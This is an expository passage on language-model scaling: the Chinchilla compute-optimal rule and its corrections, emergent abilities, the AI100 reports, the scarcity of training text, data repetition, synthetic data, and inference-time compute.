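L(N, D) is the predicted loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. E is the loss remaining with unlimited parameters and data, since even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the additional loss from limited parameters, and B/D^β is the additional loss from limited training tokens. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The structure resembles Bottou and Bousquet's division of excess error, with A/N^α corresponding to approximation error and B/D^β combining estimation and optimisation error.

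If C = 6ND is fixed, a model that is 1% larger must train on about 1% fewer tokens. The parameter term then falls by α% of its value and the data term rises by β% of its value. At the best division these changes cancel out:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

It follows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half. The three methods gave similar answers, all far from Kaplan's:

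| Estimate | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Growth of N with 100 times the compute | Growth of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 9.5 times | 10.5 times |
| Loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 8 times | 12 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 29 times | 3.5 times |

For the compute that DeepMind had spent on Gopher, its largest language model, the three methods gave a best size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, with the same compute:

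| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, a set of 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. Its average exceeded the 63.4% that professional forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023. It also needed about a quarter of the computation to run. Other differences may explain part of the advantage, because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser and a slightly different mixture of data, and its larger training set may have contained more of the test material. The comparison also covers only one pair of large runs, but the advantage is large and appears on very different kinds of test.

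Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the step size shrinks during a training run. The small steps at the end lower the loss considerably. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models, so the loss measured early in a run was higher than a shorter run with its own complete schedule would have reached. This made small compute budgets seem to need more data than they did, and made the need for data seem to grow more slowly with compute than it does. Most of Kaplan's models were also very small.

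Later work changed this explanation. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the gap to the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the table that turns tokens into numbers, called the embeddings, which holds a large share of a small model's parameters. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result, then removed the gap by correcting the compute count, the warm-up period and the optimiser settings. They found that matching the schedule to the length of the run was not essential.

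### Checks and corrections

The loss formula had an error of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the data from a published graph and found that the formula with its published constants fitted the data badly. The stated uncertainty was also implausibly small: such precision would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had made fewer than 500. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse. The corrected formula is

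L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

With these constants the exponent for N is 0.51, in line with the other two methods, so the error affected the formula but not the main advice.

The corrected formula also shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Its limited size adds 0.05 to the loss, and its limited data adds 0.13. For Chinchilla, the two terms are nearly equal, at about 0.08 each, and the total loss is 1.97, compared with 2.00 for Gopher.

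With the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so C = 6ND becomes C = 120N². For a budget of 5.9 × 10^23 operations, N is the square root of 5.9 × 10^23 / 120, or 70 billion parameters, and D is 1.4 trillion tokens, which are the figures for Chinchilla. A hundred times more compute multiplies each by ten, to 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. The corrected formula predicts that the loss would then fall from 1.97 to 1.89, removing more than half of the loss above the floor E.

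More recent work has mostly supported the rule while questioning the details. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous, differing by up to 15%, but that the choice of count hardly changed the recommended ratio. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported systematic biases in the parabola fits, which arise because the loss valley is symmetrical, like a parabola, only in special cases.

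The Chinchilla formula also assumes that having too few parameters and having too little data add to the loss separately. Kaplan and colleagues had used a formula in which the two effects interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines that interaction with Chinchilla's separate exponents. On one large set of training runs, the combined formula predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error, though the two were almost equally accurate at the farthest extrapolation.

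Using 20 tokens per parameter minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, but not the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore often train smaller models, which are cheaper to run, on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

### Foundation models

In August 2021 more than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford, introduced the term "foundation model" for models like GPT-3. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defined it as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The definition includes image models as well as language models and sets no minimum size. Its main point is that one expensive training run replaces many separate ones, and every application built on the model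 inherits its defects.

Critics objected to the name. At a Stanford workshop that month, the computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik called the models castles in the air, saying their language had no grounding in perception and action. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *Has AI Found a New Foundation?* (2021), argued that systems so unreliable and so weak at reasoning were a poor base for AI. The Stanford group answered that "foundation" described the models' role as an unfinished base on which others build, and did not imply that they were the basis of intelligence or that the base was sound. Their report had already warned that bad foundations are dangerous. The group's reply answers the objection to the word, but not Marcus and Davis's doubts about the systems' reliability.

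### Whether loss predicts particular abilities

A scaling law predicts the average loss over all tokens, but users care about particular abilities, such as three-digit addition. GPT-3 solved about 80% of these addition problems when its input included examples, while the version with 13 billion parameters solved fewer than 10%. Participants in a workshop summarized in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that new capabilities emerged merely from scaling. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many similar cases and called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

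Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed sudden jumps in ability to the scoring. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, and errors are independent, a steady rise in accuracy per token from 50% to 90% lifts the share of fully correct answers from 0.1% to 35%. Most of that improvement appears late, so it looks sudden. When the researchers gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jumps largely turned into smooth curves. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

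The jumps still matter, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and scoring does not explain all of them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on some tests models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. But models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, so loss remained a good guide to performance once the threshold was known.

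Developers now often forecast a model's accuracy on a test in two steps. They use training compute to predict the model's loss on the correct answers, then use that loss to predict accuracy. Meta did this for Llama 3 on a school science test, extrapolating over four orders of magnitude of compute, and slightly underestimated the final score. The second step needs data from models that already do better than chance, so it works poorly for an ability that no existing model has.

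### What AI100 said about large models in 2021

AI100's second panel published its report in September 2021, six months before Chinchilla. It credited the most visible advances to machine learning "powered by large-scale data and computing resources". In the chapter *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?*, the panel briefly cited Hestness and Kaplan on scaling laws, noting that performance appears to follow a power law as data or models grow. It immediately added that many researchers thought major advances would require better transfer of learning to new tasks. The panel also wrote that GPT-3 was trained on over a trillion words, several times the 300 billion tokens that Brown and colleagues report.

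The panel cited an OpenAI estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, and called such growth unsupportable. It expected researchers to return to specialised components and to combinations of neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and wrote that deep learning's dominance "may be coming to an end". The panel was largely right that the pace of compute growth could not last. Llama 3's training in 2024 took about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3's in 2020, or a doubling roughly every seven months. The prediction about deep learning was wrong, since the leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks.

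AI100 pointed to problems with very few examples to learn from, such as predicting the success of heart-lung transplants, of which surgeons had performed only a few hundred worldwide. Hoffmann and colleagues soon raised a different difficulty, the amount of data that very large models would need. They estimated that a trillion-parameter model would be best trained on 21 trillion tokens, about 70 times what GPT-3 had used, and they expected the additional data to help only if it was of high quality.

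## When good data became scarce, 2023 to 2026

### How much text there is

Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundred times more compute requires ten times more text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that training compute grows exponentially while the text on the web grows only roughly linearly, so the supply of text must eventually limit training more than compute does. Some kinds of text are already scarce, including medical and mathematical text, good code, and text in most languages other than English.

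Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, tried to estimate when models will have used all the public text that people have written. They first predicted that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, and later revised the forecast with data from 2024. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, an average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes. These figures imply a total of about 440 trillion tokens, and a simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion.

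| Source | Median estimate, trillions of tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| All pages that search engines index | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| The whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |

Villalobos and colleagues judged that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on without losing much performance. They then multiplied that amount by three to five, because a model can train on the same text several times. The two adjustments nearly cancel, which leaves an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

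The largest training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the full stock of 400 trillion tokens in about four years. The median forecast is that developers will use up the stock in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on the whole stock would have 20 trillion parameters and take about 5 × 10^28 operations to train, about 1,300 times as many as Llama 3 took. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter, to get smaller models that are cheaper to run, the stock would run out about a year earlier.

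The forecast already assumes several passes over the data, so repetition can postpone the date only if it works better than Villalobos and colleagues expected. There is little public evidence on whether developers are following the projected path, which reaches 60 to 90 trillion tokens in 2026. Marin's 18 trillion is far below that, but Marin is not among the largest runs, and OpenAI and Google did not report dataset sizes even for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

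Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a thousand trillion tokens of human text, but adding that text would delay the shortage by only a year and a half because demand grows so fast. Using it would also gravely violate users' privacy, and the text is split among rival companies. Paying ten million people to write full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year but cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

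### Training on the same text again

AI100's 2016 report described several passes over the data as the older practice and a single pass as the modern one. Several passes make sense again when fresh text runs out before computing time. In Bottou and Bousquet's terms, training is then a small-scale problem, even on trillions of tokens.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much repeating training data helps. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 passes over the data. In one set of runs, they kept the model and the compute fixed and varied only the amount of unique text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss just 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens.

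To describe such results, they replaced the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number, D′, the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions (passes minus one), and R* is a constant, estimated from the experiments at about 15. Each repetition is worth roughly a fifteenth less than the one before. With one trillion unique tokens and four passes, R is 3 and D′ = 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2)) = 3.7 trillion. With forty passes, R is 39 and D′ = 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−2.6)) = 14.9 trillion.

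| Passes over 1 trillion tokens | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 100% |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 85% |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion | 38% |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion | 8% |
| No limit | No limit | 16 trillion | 0% |

Muennighoff and colleagues treated surplus parameters in the same way and found that they lose value faster than repeated text does. A developer short of text should therefore put somewhat more of any extra compute into further passes over the text than into a larger model. In their test with 25 billion unique tokens, a model 27% smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends reached a lower loss for the same compute.

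Extra passes can make a real model worse, but this formula treats them as useless at worst. In some of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, including those with 44 passes, the loss began to rise midway through training. In about a quarter of the cases Chai and Xiong could check in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), the model ended with a higher loss than if it had seen the text only once. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and measured the value of repetition directly against matching single-pass runs instead of inferring it from a fitted formula.

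A second pass was worth 87% to 102% of fresh text, which agrees with the earlier work. After that, the value fell much faster. Chai and Xiong define a critical number of passes, at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one, and find that it is about

2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

where D counts all the tokens processed, repeats included. That is 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the average repeated token does not fall to half value until about 25 passes. The two studies used different text, and Chai and Xiong's models were much smaller, so the right number for a frontier model remains uncertain. Both support two passes, and four cost little in the larger models.

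Chai and Xiong also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether repetition harms large models more. The harm depends on the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. On a fixed dataset, a larger model has less unique text per parameter, and the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the dataset grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed. Replaying one chunk several times before moving to the next did far more harm than spreading the repeats over the whole training run.

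Under the formula fitted by Muennighoff and colleagues, a model trained on half a billion unique tokens reaches its lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data, and any further compute makes it worse. They used only one training recipe, but expected that stronger regularisation, meaning changes to training that discourage a model from memorising its examples, could prevent such a decline. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which treats data as fixed and compute as unlimited, larger models keep improving under a regularised recipe.

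The same study found that ensembling was a better use of the extra compute. The researchers trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and a different order of examples, and averaged the scores the models gave to each possible next token. Averaging cancels part of the models' mistakes because those mistakes differ somewhat. An ensemble can reach a lower loss than one large model with the same total number of parameters, and this advantage is projected to persist as size grows without limit. The drawback is that every model has to run for each prediction.

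### Selecting and generating text

The sublinear methods in the 2016 report read a fraction of the data to save time, but developers of language models now discard most of the web text they collect because their models perform better without it. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues describe, Marion and colleagues filtered Common Crawl text down to 20% of its original size, then scored what was left by how well an existing language model predicted it and removed half. Training on the remaining 10% gave the best results, and adding the rejected half appeared to be no better than repeating the half they had kept.

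This kind of selection is meant to improve on the full dataset, whereas a coreset is only meant to stand in for it. A program still has to read and score every document. The gains are modest. Marion and colleagues gained less from pruning than they would have from tripling the dataset, and Tirumala and colleagues found a benefit equal to about 20% more data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filters help mainly when the data are noisy. They gained more by adding Python code to the training text, which could help as much as doubling the data, even on tests that contained only ordinary language.

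Selecting the best text improves a dataset's quality but makes it smaller. Synthetic data, which is text generated by models, could in principle add as much text as anyone wants. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

The main objection to training on model-generated text is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2023 that when each model trains on the output of the previous one, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Sampling alone is enough to cause this, because each generation loses some material, starting with the rarest. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand documents, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly generates a thousand documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If none does, the successor cannot learn the fact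 from them or pass it on.

This argument assumes that generated text replaces human text. If developers keep the original documents in the mixture, the rare fact stays in the training data through every later generation, and Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing reduced the problem. This answers the fear of collapse, but it does not show that generated text teaches a model anything new. The best evidence that it can comes from fields where a program can check the output, such as mathematics, programming and games. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data. The check adds information that the generating model lacked by separating right answers from wrong ones. Most ordinary prose has no such check, and in 2024 Villalobos and colleagues considered it unclear whether the success would carry over.

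### Reinforcement learning and inference-time compute

Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of check during training. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, learned this way by playing against itself. The method needs no additional human text, but it needs tasks that can be scored reliably. For a language model, these might be solving mathematics problems with known answers or writing programs that must pass a set of tests.

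A developer can also leave the parameters alone and spend more computation on each answer. A model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make several attempts and keep the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one right answer, and 44 have a 99% chance. Real gains are smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and because a person or program still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

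A developer trains a model once but runs inference every time someone uses it. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model the size of Chinchilla needs about 1.4 × 10^16 operations to answer a question with ten attempts of 10,000 tokens each. About 42 million such answers would use as much computation as Chinchilla's training run. A service with many users therefore still needs a lot of computing if it relies on inference-time compute, although inference does not use up training text.

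Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of recent progress: reinforcement learning, inference-time compute, pre-training, and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Todd predicted in March 2025 that all four would keep working through 2028, and judged in October 2026 that so far they had. This judgement concerns progress as a whole and does not measure how much each driver contributed.

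### AI100's third report

AI100's third panel, which had twelve members and was chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, published *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI* on 10 November 2026. Scaling, which in the 2016 list meant algorithms for large datasets, is now in the title. In Smith's summary, the first of the report's twelve takeaways is that ever more compute and data drove the main advances in generative AI over the past five years, but that this approach is running into limits on both, which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference-time compute. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel sees a shortage of new, high-quality data and considers the compute for frontier models too expensive. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller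 models and more time to reason.

The panel's last takeaway is that few people predicted where AI would be today, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the current pace continues. The panel did not conclude that progress is about to slow. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Wooldridge on the report, raises the question of why even insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. The 2021 report suggests part of an answer. Its panel rightly expected the growth of training compute to slow, but even the slower growth was enough for large gains.

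Todd compared predictions of AI progress with what happened over the following 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Those who overestimated it were mainly the heads of AI companies, and they did so only slightly.

### Hooker's argument and the evidence of continued progress

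Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher and member of the 2026 panel, argues that simply building larger models is a poor bet because the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing. Chinchilla fits this view in that it outperformed a model four times its size, but it did so by training on more data, which is also a form of scaling. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* discusses Hooker's case from an investor's perspective. It accepts that Hooker may be right about the technical limits but warns that the timing is risky, since anyone who had bet against scaling would have faced a rise of roughly 800% in Nvidia's shares since 2022.

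Measurements of what models can do show no slowdown so far. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the research organisation METR tracks the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 this was about one hour. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the length doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software work, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning also works best.

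Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to using this trend to forecast ordinary work. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated. This is a serious objection to forecasts about real jobs, but it does not undermine METR's measurements on its own tasks.

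Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. This partly supports Hooker, because developers no longer need as large a model to get the same performance. It also helps those who favour scale, because cheaper computation lets them afford more attempts and longer reasoning.

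METR's and Epoch AI's figures show that progress continued while fresh text was becoming scarcer. They cannot show how much of that progress came from data, because successive models differ in size, reinforcement learning, inference-time compute and software as well as training text. Isolating the effect of data requires training models with equal compute and different amounts of fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues did this, but their largest model had 9 billion parameters.
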